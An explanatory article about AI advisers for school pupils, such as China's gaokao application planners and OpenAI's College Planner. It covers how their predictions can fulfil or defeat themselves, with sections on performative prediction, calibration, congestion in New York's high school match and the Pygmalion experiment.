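# AI advice to young people that makes its own predictions come true

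## How AI came to advise pupils on courses, colleges and careers

AI advisers for school pupils are programs, most of them now chatbots, that suggest courses, colleges and careers. Many of the suggestions rest on predictions of how a pupil will fare, which the software makes by comparing the pupil's marks, exam rank and interests with the records of earlier pupils. If the pupil acts on a prediction, it may come true partly for that reason, which makes it a self-fulfilling prediction. For example, a girl who hears that she will probably fail advanced mathematics may drop it. She then never learns the mathematics and scores poorly on later tests, so anyone who looks back at the warning will think it was sound.

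The worry that advice to pupils can make its own predictions come true is older than AI. For generations, teachers, counselors and exam boards have used forecasts to sort and advise pupils, and much of the research on the effect is about schools that used no software. Software has changed the price of the advice and the number of pupils who can get it.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

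A prediction is a statement, often a probability, about how a particular young person will turn out. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford an education consultant and instead used several chatbots to learn which universities and majors across China his son could get into with his exam score. The chatbots' answers were predictions about what would probably happen if the son applied, and they left open whether he should.

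A recommendation is advice to take or avoid a course, school, college or career, whether or not anyone states the prediction behind it. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) describes Sunshine Gaokao, a free service run by China's education ministry. A pupil enters elective subjects and exam ranking and receives suggestions of where to apply, which the pupil can ignore. In Guangdong province, candidates log in to the exam authority's website, file their own choices and confirm them with a code from a text message, according to the Shenzhen exam office's guide for applicants, *深圳市2026年全国普通高校招生志愿填报指南* (深圳市招生考试办公室, 2026).

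A pupil has no say in an admission decision. Under Shanghai's admission rules, 上海市教育考试院's *上海市2026年普通高等学校招生志愿填报与投档录取实施办法* (2026), universities admit undergraduates mainly on their exam scores, with a record of the pupil's wider development as a secondary reference. A candidate whose score is too low for a program gets no place in it, regardless of what the family or its chatbot thought.

In practice, predictions, recommendations and decisions are easily confused. A list of twenty "suitable" universities is a recommendation, but somebody had to predict admission chances to draw it up, and an anxious family may read it as if the universities had already decided. The difference matters because an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose a pupil has a 40 percent chance of finishing an engineering degree. Whether to advise against engineering still depends on how much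 the pupil wants it, what they would lose by failing, and what the alternative is.

### China's free application planners

The most widespread AI advice of this kind is for pupils taking the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. The gaokao is often Chinese pupils' only way to impress admissions officials, according to Fortune (2025), whereas American applicants present years of school records, test scores and essays. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reported that some 12.9 million people registered for the exam in 2026. After the scores come out, candidates have a short time to submit a list of choices. These lists usually have roughly 50 entries, and up to 112 in Liaoning province, chosen from more than 3,000 universities and 2,000 majors, according to *Can AI Bridge the College Application Gap?* from the Chinese technology outlet Machine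 Heart.

Families used to ask teachers, relatives or private consultants for help. Xinhua reported that some consultants charge tens of thousands of yuan for one-to-one service, and that others have had only brief training. Technology companies then offered free alternatives. In May 2025 Tencent added a gaokao agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) to its QQ Browser, and in June its Yuanbao chatbot began to offer personalized application advice, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches AI tool for college application advice post-gaokao* (2025). Alibaba's Quark released a recommendation model in the same week as Yuanbao's feature.

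A year later the planners had become a standard product. Zhang listed four free planners launched around June 10, 2026: an application agent in Alibaba's Qwen, a joint service from Yuanbao and QQ Browser, a gaokao section in Baidu's Wenxin assistant, and a planning service in ByteDance's Doubao. The ministry relaunched Sunshine Gaokao on June 13. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) described the companies' launches as part of a contest to win users and to build AI models into everyday services.

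A family typically enters the pupil's exam score, rank within the province, subjects taken, and preferences such as a city or field of study, and receives a list of universities and majors. Machine Heart's *Can an AI Agent Redesign College Admission Decisions?* described Qwen's agent as also providing an application report, a calendar of the steps ahead, and a question-and-answer service. The agent also remembers what it has learned about the user between conversations. Alibaba tested it on 400,000 simulated applicants. This may be a good way to find faulty lists before real pupils see them, but it can't show how the advice changes a pupil's later schooling, because simulated applicants don't go on to study anywhere.

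The core calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a pupil ranks 20,000th in the province, and the last person admitted to a program ranked 21,500th, 22,000th and 20,800th in the past three years. The pupil would have got in each time, so admission looks likely. Rank is more useful than the raw score because a hard paper lowers everybody's marks but leaves their order much the same. The estimate assumes that this year's applicants behave like last year's, which could stop being true if many of them use the same planners. A final-year pupil in Tianjin complained to Xinhua that AI "mechanically matches scores and rankings based on historical data" and takes no account of her personality or her family's plans for work.

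Her complaint concerns a limit in what the planners predict. Past admission lines are good evidence about who gets in, but it is harder to predict whether a pupil will do well in the program or want the job it leads to. The ministry's service does use employment data and surveys of graduates, but these describe earlier graduates as a group, and those graduates chose their majors under the advice given at the time.

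There is still a good case for the planners. The Guangzhou driver told He that his family had previously known only about universities near home, and that his son, who grew up in Shanxi in the north, might now be able to study in Shenzhen as he had hoped. Without a chatbot, a family like that would probably get no advice, or advice from people who know three or four local colleges. Any harm from AI advice has to be weighed against what such families had before.

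How many people use these tools is uncertain. Zhang cited a forecast by iiMedia Research, a market-research firm, of more than 92 million users in 2026, or about seven for every registered candidate. Parents and other relatives must make up part of the difference. The forecast may also count a family once for each app it tried, but Zhang's article doesn't give the firm's method, so this is a guess. The same firm found that 78.4 percent of candidates had used AI to look for universities or draft an application plan. That would be about ten million people, which is at least possible.

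### College Planner

The share of American teenagers who reported using AI to research their options after high school rose from 26 to 46 percent during 2025, according to Education Week (2026). On October 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced College Planner, a tool specifically for them. It is part of ChatGPT for Teens, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI had presented in August (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18, get that version automatically.

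College Planner does much less than the Chinese planners. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT College Planner* (2026), an article for college marketing staff, gives the most detailed outside account. It says the first version is for US pupils in grades 10 to 12 who intend to go to a four-year college. For each college on a pupil's list, the tool gathers the application requirements, deadlines, tasks and financial-aid steps into one plan. The pupil marks progress, sees what comes next, and can ask what a requirement means or where to find scholarships and fee waivers. OpenAI says it aims to help with these practical steps "without taking over the personal work" of choosing where to apply.

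On that description, College Planner recommends tasks but does not predict a pupil's chances or recommend a college. However, as Digital Matters pointed out, OpenAI has not said how a college gets onto the list, or whether the tool will rank or suggest any. A pupil can also ask ordinary ChatGPT which colleges would suit someone with a B average and an interest in nursing, receive six names, and enter them in the planner, which will then help with the applications. Any steering would then have happened in the earlier conversation.

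Pupils may not yet have access to the tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* had no entry for it up to October 30, and it is also missing from the feature list on OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, although that list is not presented as complete.

### Four ideas for testing the effect

Researchers use a few ideas from statistics to find out whether this advice changes pupils' lives, and in which direction. The numbers below are invented.

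The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to the same person if the prediction or advice had been different. Suppose a boy asks an AI adviser about taking physics, is told his chances are poor, chooses geography and goes on to a business degree. If the adviser had encouraged him, he might have become an engineer, or he might have failed physics and taken the same business degree a year late. Any claim that advice helped or harmed a pupil is partly a claim about this alternative, which nobody can observe. A classmate who did take physics is a poor comparison, because she may have been better at mathematics to begin with.

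Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates. If an adviser gives 100 pupils a 70 percent chance of passing physics and about 70 pass, its estimates are well calibrated at that level. If only 50 pass, they are too high. Calibration is a useful test of a forecaster, but it compares the forecast with what happened after the pupils heard it. Suppose 50 out of 100 pupils would pass if they heard no forecast. The adviser tells them their chance is 30 percent, some get discouraged, and only 30 pass. The adviser is then perfectly calibrated for these pupils, even though its forecast lowered their pass rate.

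A randomized trial can show roughly what would have happened without the estimate, because chance decides who sees it. For example, a researcher could show 2,000 pupils a description of the physics course and toss a coin for each one to decide whether they also see the adviser's estimate of their chances. The two groups would be alike, on average, in ability, ambition and family income. If 40 percent of the pupils who saw the estimate went on to take and pass physics, against 46 percent of those who didn't, the estimate would be the likely cause of the gap. This average could hide some pupils whom a low estimate spurred to work harder.

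Schools seldom let researchers assign pupils at random, so researchers also look for rules that happen to have a similar effect. In a regression discontinuity, they compare people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a school puts every pupil who scores 60 or more on an entrance test into an advanced class. A pupil with 59 and a pupil with 60 differ by perhaps one lucky guess. If the pupils who scored 60 are far ahead of those who scored 59 two years later, the class probably caused the difference. This comparison holds only for pupils near the cut-off, since someone with 35 might have struggled in the advanced class. It also fails if teachers can raise a favorite's score from 59 to 60.

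### The argument in five premises

The case that AI advice harms young people by making its own predictions come true needs five premises.

1. Young people act on the advice.
2. The advice rests on predictions from past records.
3. Acting on the advice changes what they learn and which options stay open to them.
4. The change moves outcomes towards the prediction.
5. The resulting path is worse than another they could have had.

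The evidence for each premise differs in both kind and strength. To test the first, researchers can ask pupils what they did or, better, compare the advice with the applications they filed. Heavy use of a planner does not show that pupils follow its advice. The Tianjin pupil, for example, intended to use AI to gather information and to trust her teachers and parents where they disagreed with it.

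Published descriptions of the Chinese planners, which match pupils to past admissions data, come close to establishing the second premise. The premise holds less clearly for a general chatbot, which may suggest that a pupil consider nursing without making any explicit forecast about them. College Planner, as OpenAI announced it, does not meet the premise.

Admission rules alone can help make a prediction about a pupil come true. Shanghai's universities group their majors by the school subjects they require, so a pupil who drops a subject on someone's advice becomes ineligible for some of those groups before sitting the exam. How much less the pupil learns as a result has to be measured.

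The fourth premise is a claim about cause and effect, so supporting it requires trials or cut-off comparisons like those above. Most of these studied teachers, school classes and risk scores, so applying their findings to a chatbot requires further argument. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a discouraging forecast can provoke a pupil into proving it wrong.

Establishing the fifth premise requires knowing what would have happened to the pupil without the prediction, and judging which outcome is worse. The first four premises can all be true of a pupil who ends up better off. For example, a girl who is told she would make a good doctor, and studies harder because of it, also fulfils a prediction.

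## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling or self-defeating

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a new way, which makes the belief true. His best-known example was a bank run. A rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, but the bank has lent most of it out and can't pay them all at once, so it fails.

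King and Mertens (2023) report in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that John Venn noted in 1866, before the term existed, that publishing general remarks about human conduct may influence that conduct. Their definition suits schools better than Merton's because it doesn't require the belief to start out false. An adviser who gives a pupil a 40 percent chance of passing may have good grounds for the number and still affect the result.

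### Four conditions

For King and Mertens, a prediction fulfills itself if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible.
2. Somebody uses it, either by acting on it or just by coming to expect the outcome.
3. The outcome, or the way people measure it, is sensitive to that use.
4. The predicted outcome comes about because of that use.

Suppose an AI adviser tells a boy that he won't get into a certain university. If he applies anyway and is rejected, the prediction was correct but did not fulfill itself, because nobody acted on it. If he believes the adviser and leaves the university off his list, the prediction meets all four conditions, because it led him not to apply and he could not get in without applying.

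Whether he lost a place because of this depends on his exam rank. If his rank was good enough, the prediction reversed the outcome, and King and Mertens call it transformative. If the university would have rejected him anyway, they call the prediction operative. They still count it as self-fulfilling, because the actual reason he isn't there is that he didn't apply. The difference matters to anyone measuring the effect of advice, because in the operative case he doesn't attend the university with or without the prediction, so comparing the two outcomes will show no effect.

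People can treat a prediction as credible without much evidence for it. King and Mertens mention that they may do so because the predictor has a good reputation, because others rely on the prediction, or because it is available when they need one. A family with no consultant and two days left to file a list may well trust a chatbot because it is available.

The third condition covers two different mechanisms. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more. Or the teacher may change nothing in class but mark the pupil's essays more kindly, which raises the marks without improving the learning. King and Mertens point out that kind marking can do little to fulfil a prediction that a pupil will get at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions right. For the same reason, externally marked exams give better evidence than teachers' marks of their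 own pupils that a prediction changed what the pupils learned.

Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling also depends on how it is stated. The girl described earlier, who drops advanced mathematics after a warning, never fails it, so the literal prediction does not come true. Her choice does help make true the broader claim behind it, that she will be weak at mathematics. A researcher therefore has to specify the outcome, such as her score on a mathematics test two years later, before asking whether the prediction affected it.

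### Correct forecasts, selection and warnings

Many forecasts come true without affecting the outcome. A teacher might write in a private notebook that a pupil who has missed half the year will fail Friday's exam. If the pupil fails, the forecast didn't cause the failure, because nobody else saw the forecast and the teacher didn't act on it.

Selection is harder to distinguish from self-fulfillment. Suppose a school puts the pupils it expects to do badly in a lower class, and two years later they average 45 points on a common test while the upper class averages 70. The school's expectation has come true, but the placement probably didn't cause the whole 25-point gap, because the school chose weaker pupils for the lower class and they would probably have scored lower in either class. If they would have averaged 50 in the upper class, the placement lowered their average by 5 points, and the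 other 20 points of the gap come from differences that existed before the school sorted them.

Sometimes people make a prediction hoping it will be self-defeating, meaning that the response to it will make it wrong. US school districts use early warning systems, software that scores pupils by their risk of failing or dropping out, so that schools can help them. Kim and Perdomo (2023) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that if the help works, pupils marked as unlikely to graduate do graduate, and the software's predictions look inaccurate.

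Whether a prediction fulfills or defeats itself often depends on what people do with it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the research, compares two hospital forecasts. A high predicted risk that a patient will soon return to the hospital may lead staff to arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient out. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and then the patient dies. Similarly, when a pupil seems likely to fail a course, a school can offer tutoring or suggest an easier course.

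### The formal version

Kim and Perdomo express this dependence as a probability. A pupil succeeds with probability p\*(x, ŷ), where x is what the adviser knows about the pupil, such as past marks and exam rank, and ŷ (read "y-hat") is the prediction, or the decision that goes with it. In a forecast of tomorrow's rain, p\* would depend on x alone, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. When p\* also depends on ŷ, a prediction about a person changes that person's outcome, which is called outcome performativity.

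A prediction is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards the predicted value, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome away from that value. In the earlier physics example, a forecast of 30 percent was self-fulfilling because it lowered the pass rate from 50 to 30 percent, so p\*(x, 0.3) = 0.3. If the same forecast had alarmed the pupils into studying and 60 percent had passed, p\*(x, 0.3) would be 0.6 and the forecast would have been self-defeating.

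The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it treats x as fixed. This is reasonable for past records, since a prediction can't change the marks a pupil got last year, but less reasonable for things that families can alter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model of school success counts the books in the home. Second, the formula assumes that each pupil's outcome depends only on the prediction about that pupil, which is false when pupils compete for the same places.

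Outcome performativity is a special case of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020. Their starting point is that using a predictive model can change the data that the model later meets. In the notation that Kehrenberg and colleagues use in their survey, θ stands for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the pupils and outcomes that result once a school uses that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. There are then two ways for a model to be the best one:

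- A stable model θₛ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) of all models θ. No other model would fit the data that θₛ produced any better.
- An optimal model θₒ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ. Here each model has to face the data that it would itself produce.

A school that retrains its model every year on the latest results may reach a stable model, one that further retraining would not change. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the school is sure to reach one only if the error measure and people's responses are smooth enough. The optimal model is harder to find, because the school would need to know how pupils would have responded to models it never used.

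### When two opposite forecasts are both right

In an invented example, an adviser can give a certain kind of pupil either of two predictions, and either would prove accurate. If the adviser says the chance of passing the final mathematics exam is 40 percent and recommends basic mathematics, the pupil takes the basic course and has a 40 percent chance of passing. If the adviser says 70 percent and recommends advanced mathematics, the same pupil takes the advanced course and has a 70 percent chance of passing the same exam. In symbols, p\*(x, 0.4) = 0.4 and p\*(x, 0.7) = 0.7.

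If 100 such pupils meet an adviser who always says 40 percent, about 40 pass. With an adviser who always says 70 percent, about 70 pass. Both forecasts are well calibrated, so a school that checks either one against the results will be satisfied. The school cannot use calibration to choose between the advisers, even though 30 more pupils pass under the second. Both forecasts are also stable, because the results give neither adviser a reason to change. A statistician who had seen only the first adviser's results would conclude that 40 percent was the right number for these pupils.

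Other measures of accuracy do distinguish the two forecasts, but not by how well they serve the pupils' interests. A common one is the squared error, the average of the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. It is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the first adviser and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the second, so the second scores slightly better. If the forecasts were instead 20 and 60 percent, again both calibrated, the errors would be 0.16 and 0.24, and the first adviser would score better even though 40 fewer pupils would pass. A calibrated forecast has a low squared error whenever the outcome is nearly certain, whether that outcome is a pass or a fail.

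Choosing the second adviser therefore requires a judgment that passing is better than failing. Kim and Perdomo describe this as a tension between forecasting and steering. A designer who only wants good forecasts can minimize the squared error. A designer who wants pupils to pass can minimize 1 − y, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but this does not measure the forecast's accuracy. The first adviser scores 0.6 on this measure and the second scores 0.3, so the second is better because its score is lower.

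They propose a model that estimates, for each pupil, what would happen under every prediction or decision the adviser might make. Neither goal is built into the model, so whoever uses it chooses the goal. They proved that one fairly simple model can support close to the best decisions for a whole collection of goals, even conflicting ones, however complicated people's real responses are. The proof requires that the goals and the competing decision rules are easy to compute.

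The method for learning such a model requires records in which chance decided what each person was told or given. A school that has always sent pupils of this kind to basic mathematics has no record of how they do in the advanced course, and more years of the same placements won't provide one.

The example also doesn't show whether hearing "70 percent" encouraged the pupil or the advanced course alone produced the result, because the pupil got both. If it was the course alone, an adviser could get the same result by recommending advanced mathematics without giving a number.

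### Finding forecasts that stay calibrated

The example was set up to make the 40 and 70 percent forecasts right, but it is less obvious that a calibrated forecast exists whenever people respond to what they hear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people can respond to a public prediction in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still turn out right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts this history and adds a practical way to find such forecasts, which the earlier work lacked.

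The 1954 results rest on a fixed point. Suppose low forecasts make pupils work harder and high ones make them complacent, so that a pupil who hears a chance p passes with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A pupil told 20 percent passes with probability 80 percent, and a pupil told 80 percent passes with probability 50 percent, so both forecasts are badly wrong. But a pupil told 60 percent passes with probability 60 percent, so an adviser can say 60 percent and be right. If the pass rate changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one such forecast must exist.

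Schools' responses often don't change gradually with the forecast. Perdomo notes that counselors commonly give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose every pupil with a forecast below 50 percent gets a tutor and has a 70 percent chance of passing, while every other pupil gets no tutor and has a 40 percent chance. Then no forecast can be correct, because a pupil given a forecast of 40 percent gets a tutor and has a 70 percent chance, while a pupil given a forecast of 70 percent gets no tutor and has a 40 percent chance.

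An adviser could get around this problem by giving a randomly chosen third of these pupils a forecast just under 50 percent and the rest one just over it. Of 300 pupils, the 100 with the lower forecast would get a tutor and 70 of them would pass, while 80 of the other 200 would pass. That makes 150 passes out of 300, which matches a forecast of about 50 percent for everybody. The match is a little artificial, since separating the two groups would show a pass rate of 70 percent among pupils told 49.9 percent and 40 percent among those told 50.1 percent. Perdomo's guarantee for cases like this covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

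Perdomo's general method works through people one at a time. After each result, a learning algorithm adjusts its next forecasts so that its errors roughly cancel out, both overall and on a list of finer tests, such as those within groups of pupils. The final forecaster uses a rule chosen at random from those the algorithm used. Its remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a hundred times as many people make it about ten times smaller. The method needs no assumption about how people respond to forecasts, as long as the outcomes stay within a known range.

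This answers Morgenstern, but Perdomo also shows that the resulting forecasts can be poor. In his example, a forecast p of 50 percent or less leads to a true rate of p plus one percentage point, and a higher forecast leads to p minus one point. If pupils responded this way, their pass rate would always be within one point of the adviser's forecast. An adviser who mixed forecasts of 50 percent and just above it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but half the pupils would pass and the forecasts would not distinguish them from the half who fail. If the adviser told everybody 100 percent, 99 in 100 would pass, and the squared error would fall from about 0.25 to 0.01. Telling everybody 0 percent would be just as accurate, but only 1 in 100 would pass.

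The example proves that calibration guarantees very little when outcomes follow forecasts. Real pupils are presumably less suggestible than in the example, and experiments are needed to find out how closely their results follow forecasts.

### Congestion in the New York high school match

Popular schools have a limited number of seats, so a pupil's chance of getting in also depends on what other pupils are told. Suppose a program has 100 seats and 300 pupils who meet its requirements, of whom only 60 usually apply. All 60 get in, so software trained on past records would correctly predict that any one of the 300 has an excellent chance. If the software tells all 300 this, and half of the 240 who don't usually apply decide to do so, there will be 180 applicants for 100 seats, and their chance of getting in will fall to 56 percent. This effect is called congestion, and it makes the prediction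 self-defeating.

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, studied this problem with New York City's public schools. The city's eighth-graders rank their choices from more than 900 high school programs, and a central algorithm matches each pupil to one. Since the 2024–25 admissions cycle, the city has also shown every applicant their estimated chance of an offer from particular programs. "High" means at least 99 percent, "Low" means less than 1 percent, and "Medium" means anything in between.

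The researchers wanted to recommend good programs to pupils from middle schools that rarely send anyone to them. They counted a high school as high-performing if it met set levels for graduation, college readiness and safety. A pupil could be recommended a program if it was within 45 minutes of home and their chance of an offer was High. In the 2024–25 data, about 11,500 pupils were eligible to be recommended at least one of 56 programs.

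Before sending any recommendations, the researchers simulated what would happen if every eligible pupil received every suitable one. They took the pupils' actual submitted lists, assumed that a share of pupils would add one recommended program at the top, and reran the match. When 20 percent did so, the acceptance rate for pupils with a High chance, who had all seen an estimate of at least 99 percent, fell below 80 percent at 7 of the 56 programs. When half did so, this happened at 15 programs.

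Congestion did the most harm to pupils with the fewest alternatives. At 20 percent adoption, pupils eligible for five or more of the programs got into the recommended program they applied to 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for pupils eligible for only one. For example, Bronx Latin was the only eligible school in the Bronx, and 1,304 pupils had no other option on the researchers' list, so they would all have received the same recommendation.

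Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by capping the number of pupils who receive a recommendation for each program. Their software starts with high caps, simulates the match, and lowers the cap wherever too many pupils with a High chance would miss out. It repeats this until every program passes. A second step shares out the permitted recommendations so that as many pupils as possible get at least one, before anybody gets several. The simulation compared the two steps with the uncapped approach at 20 percent adoption:

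| Method | Recommendations sent | Pupils advised | Applicants who got in | Pupils placed in a recommended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, spread across pupils | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

With caps and spreading, the software sent about 10,000 fewer recommendations and placed 147 more pupils, and 76.2 percent of pupils with only one eligible program got in.

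The team then ran a randomized trial in the fall of 2025, with much stricter settings. They used only 15 programs and set the caps so that at least 95 percent of applicants with a High chance should still get in even if 40 percent of pupils took the advice. The parents of 444 pupils received emails listing the recommended programs. Another 822 pupils formed the control group, and the team worked out which programs the emails would have recommended for each of them. Every pupil could see the city's ordinary estimates, so the trial tested the effect of drawing attention to certain programs.

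Among pupils whose parents got the emails, 16.4 percent put a recommended program somewhere on their list, compared with 10.5 percent of the control group. If the emails had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one trial in 100 (p=0.011). The effect on where pupils ended up is less certain. In the email group, 5.6 percent matched to a recommended program, compared with 3.3 percent of the control group. The p-value is 0.071 with the adjustment for borough and school size that the researchers had planned in advance, and 0.104 without it. The 5.6 percent amounts to 25 pupils, about ten more than the control group's rate would give. The effect is probably real, but a second trial could easily show a smaller one or none.

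None of the pupils who got the emails was rejected by a recommended program, but this is weak evidence that the caps worked. No group received uncapped recommendations, and in the control group only one of the 28 pupils considered for such a program missed out. Even without caps, a few hundred pupils would hardly have caused congestion in a city with more than 70,000 applicants. The evidence that uncapped advice would have defeated itself comes from the simulation.

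The simulation reproduced 98.2 percent of matches for the year it was based on, but only 88.6 percent for the following year. When the researchers recalculated the caps from the new applications, the safe number of recommendations dropped to zero at 4 of the 15 programs. Caps based on last year's records can therefore be wrong for the same reason as last year's admission chances, and the team advises leaving a wide margin.

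Caps also do not create seats, so some applicants would still lose places to the newcomers. The researchers chose to protect pupils with a High chance and accepted that these losses would fall on applicants with lower chances. They estimated that if every pupil followed the recommendations, at most 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils would be placed at the 15 programs. Helping many more of them would require more places at good schools.

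The city's estimates can also work in the other direction, because a pupil who sees "Low" beside a program and leaves it off the list will certainly not get in. The label means a chance below 1 percent, so almost all such pupils would have missed out anyway, and the prediction is operative in King and Mertens's sense. A less accurate tool that gave the same label to pupils with a real chance would discourage many of them from applying, and admissions results would not reveal the mistake because those pupils would never have applied.

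### Similar applications in China

China's university admissions are open to the same kind of congestion. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (Dai and Liu, 2026) explains that applicants get into the first program on their list whose cut-off their exam rank meets, and get no place if they meet none of the cut-offs. The cut-offs depend on who applies, so they come out only after everyone has submitted their list.

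Planners therefore rely on earlier years' cut-offs, which made a program look safe for the pupil ranked 20,000th in the earlier example. But suppose the program has 60 seats. If 100 pupils ranked between 18,000 and 20,000 make the same calculation and so put it near the top of their lists, they may fill it, and the pupil ranked 20,000th will then miss out.

In 北京日报's *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026), Xu Qicheng, a senior teacher in Anhui province who has advised applicants for many years, warned that many families use the same few AI programs, so pupils with equal scores get almost identical suggestions. Their applications then concentrate on the same choices, he said, and more of these pupils end up without a place in that round. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reported that education experts also warned of a surge in similar applications.

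In 南方+'s *让AI帮填高考志愿火了！专家提醒：容易掉坑* (2026), Zheng Sishou, who is responsible for the Qwen planner at Alibaba, said that two applicants with the same score, subjects and province get completely different answers if their needs and preferences differ. Chen Hao, who teaches artificial intelligence at Xidian University, agreed that personalized planners can avoid some of the crowding that older tools caused. Personalization should help to the extent that pupils' preferences vary. If most of them ask for a big city and a major with secure jobs, even a personalized planner will send many of them to the same places.

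A small test by the state news agency Xinhua gives some reason to doubt that everybody gets the same list. For *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？*, its reporters 李, 周 and 赵 (2025) posed as an applicant and asked several AI tools for universities at three levels of difficulty. Only two of the nine universities overlapped. Pupils who use different tools would therefore tend to apply to different universities, though the disagreement also suggests that some tools gave worse advice than others. The test doesn't show what happens when thousands of pupils with similar ranks consult the same tool, which is what worried Xu.

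There is some evidence that shared advice can move Chinese cut-offs. Dai and Liu cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, which found that admission ranks for journalism shifted measurably after one influencer commented on the major. AI planners also reach a very large audience. Zhang cites market research in which more than 60 percent of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. But the warnings about AI are so far based on experience and reasoning, and none of these articles measures how much the planners have moved a cut-off.

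A simulation can't settle the matter either if it leaves out competition. Dai and Liu used a language model to simulate 90 applicants, who each listed eight programs and then revised the list after getting advice based on their own rank. The share who got in rose from 90 to 99 percent. The simulation used fixed cut-offs from a real admission year, so it shows what such advice could do for one applicant while everybody else applies as before. If a whole province took the same advice, the cut-offs would move.

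The Chinese system limits the damage by letting pupils list about 50 choices. A pupil who misses one crowded program usually moves down to the next, and would have to miss all of them to end up with nothing. The pupils most at risk are those whose whole list comes from one planner and contains no choice well below their rank. A company could check for the problem in advance by running many simulated applicants through its planner and comparing how often it recommends each program with the number of seats.

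## Whether teachers' expectations and test labels change pupils' results

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested how much pupils' results depend on what people expect of them. In most of these studies, only a belief differs, either the teacher's belief about the pupil or the pupil's own, while the pupil's class and courses stay the same. The researchers then look for a change in later test scores or schooling.

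### From expectation to result

The usual explanation is that teachers treat pupils according to what they expect of them, which changes how hard the pupils work and how they rate their own ability, and eventually changes their results. Suppose a teacher reads in a new pupil's file that she is weak at mathematics. He gives her easier problems and turns to someone else when she hesitates. She covers less of the course, decides she is bad at the subject and stops doing the homework, so by June the description in her file is accurate.

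Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, summarize psychological research on how teachers' expectations affect the way they treat pupils. Teachers may be warmer to pupils they expect to do well, give them more attention and harder material, comment more on their work than on their behavior, and allow them more chances to succeed. A 1985 review linked all four habits to both expectations and achievement, most strongly the first two.

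What a pupil's file says about her doesn't always change her results. Her teacher may not believe it, or she may set out to prove him wrong. A test label can also influence a pupil without a teacher's involvement, when she opens the report at home and reads that she is "Advanced" or "Failing."

### The Pygmalion experiment

Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, tested whether test labels could change pupils' results by changing what teachers expected. They ran the experiment in a public elementary school that they called Oak School, where most of the children were poor. They told the teachers that a new test, the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition," could identify children who were about to make rapid intellectual progress, but it was an ordinary IQ test. They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the children, picked at random, so the experiment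 was a randomized trial of the effect of teachers' beliefs.

The children took the test again eight months later. Their average gains in IQ points were:

| Grade | Children named | Gain of named children | Gain of other children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
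| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

Chance would produce an overall difference that large about 2 times in 100. But most of the difference came from 19 children in the first two grades. From the third grade up, the named children did about as well as the others.

Critics doubted that the test had measured those 19 children properly. The psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out in 1968 that very young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions. Some of the scores are hard to believe. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists five children whose IQs supposedly rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. A child with a true IQ of 17 could not have sat the test. Jussim notes that the difference between the groups disappears without these five children. Removing the biggest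 gains from one group will shrink any difference, but doing so still shows how much the result depended on a few strange scores.

The teachers gave the second test themselves and knew which children were supposed to bloom, so they could also have coached those children, perhaps without meaning to.

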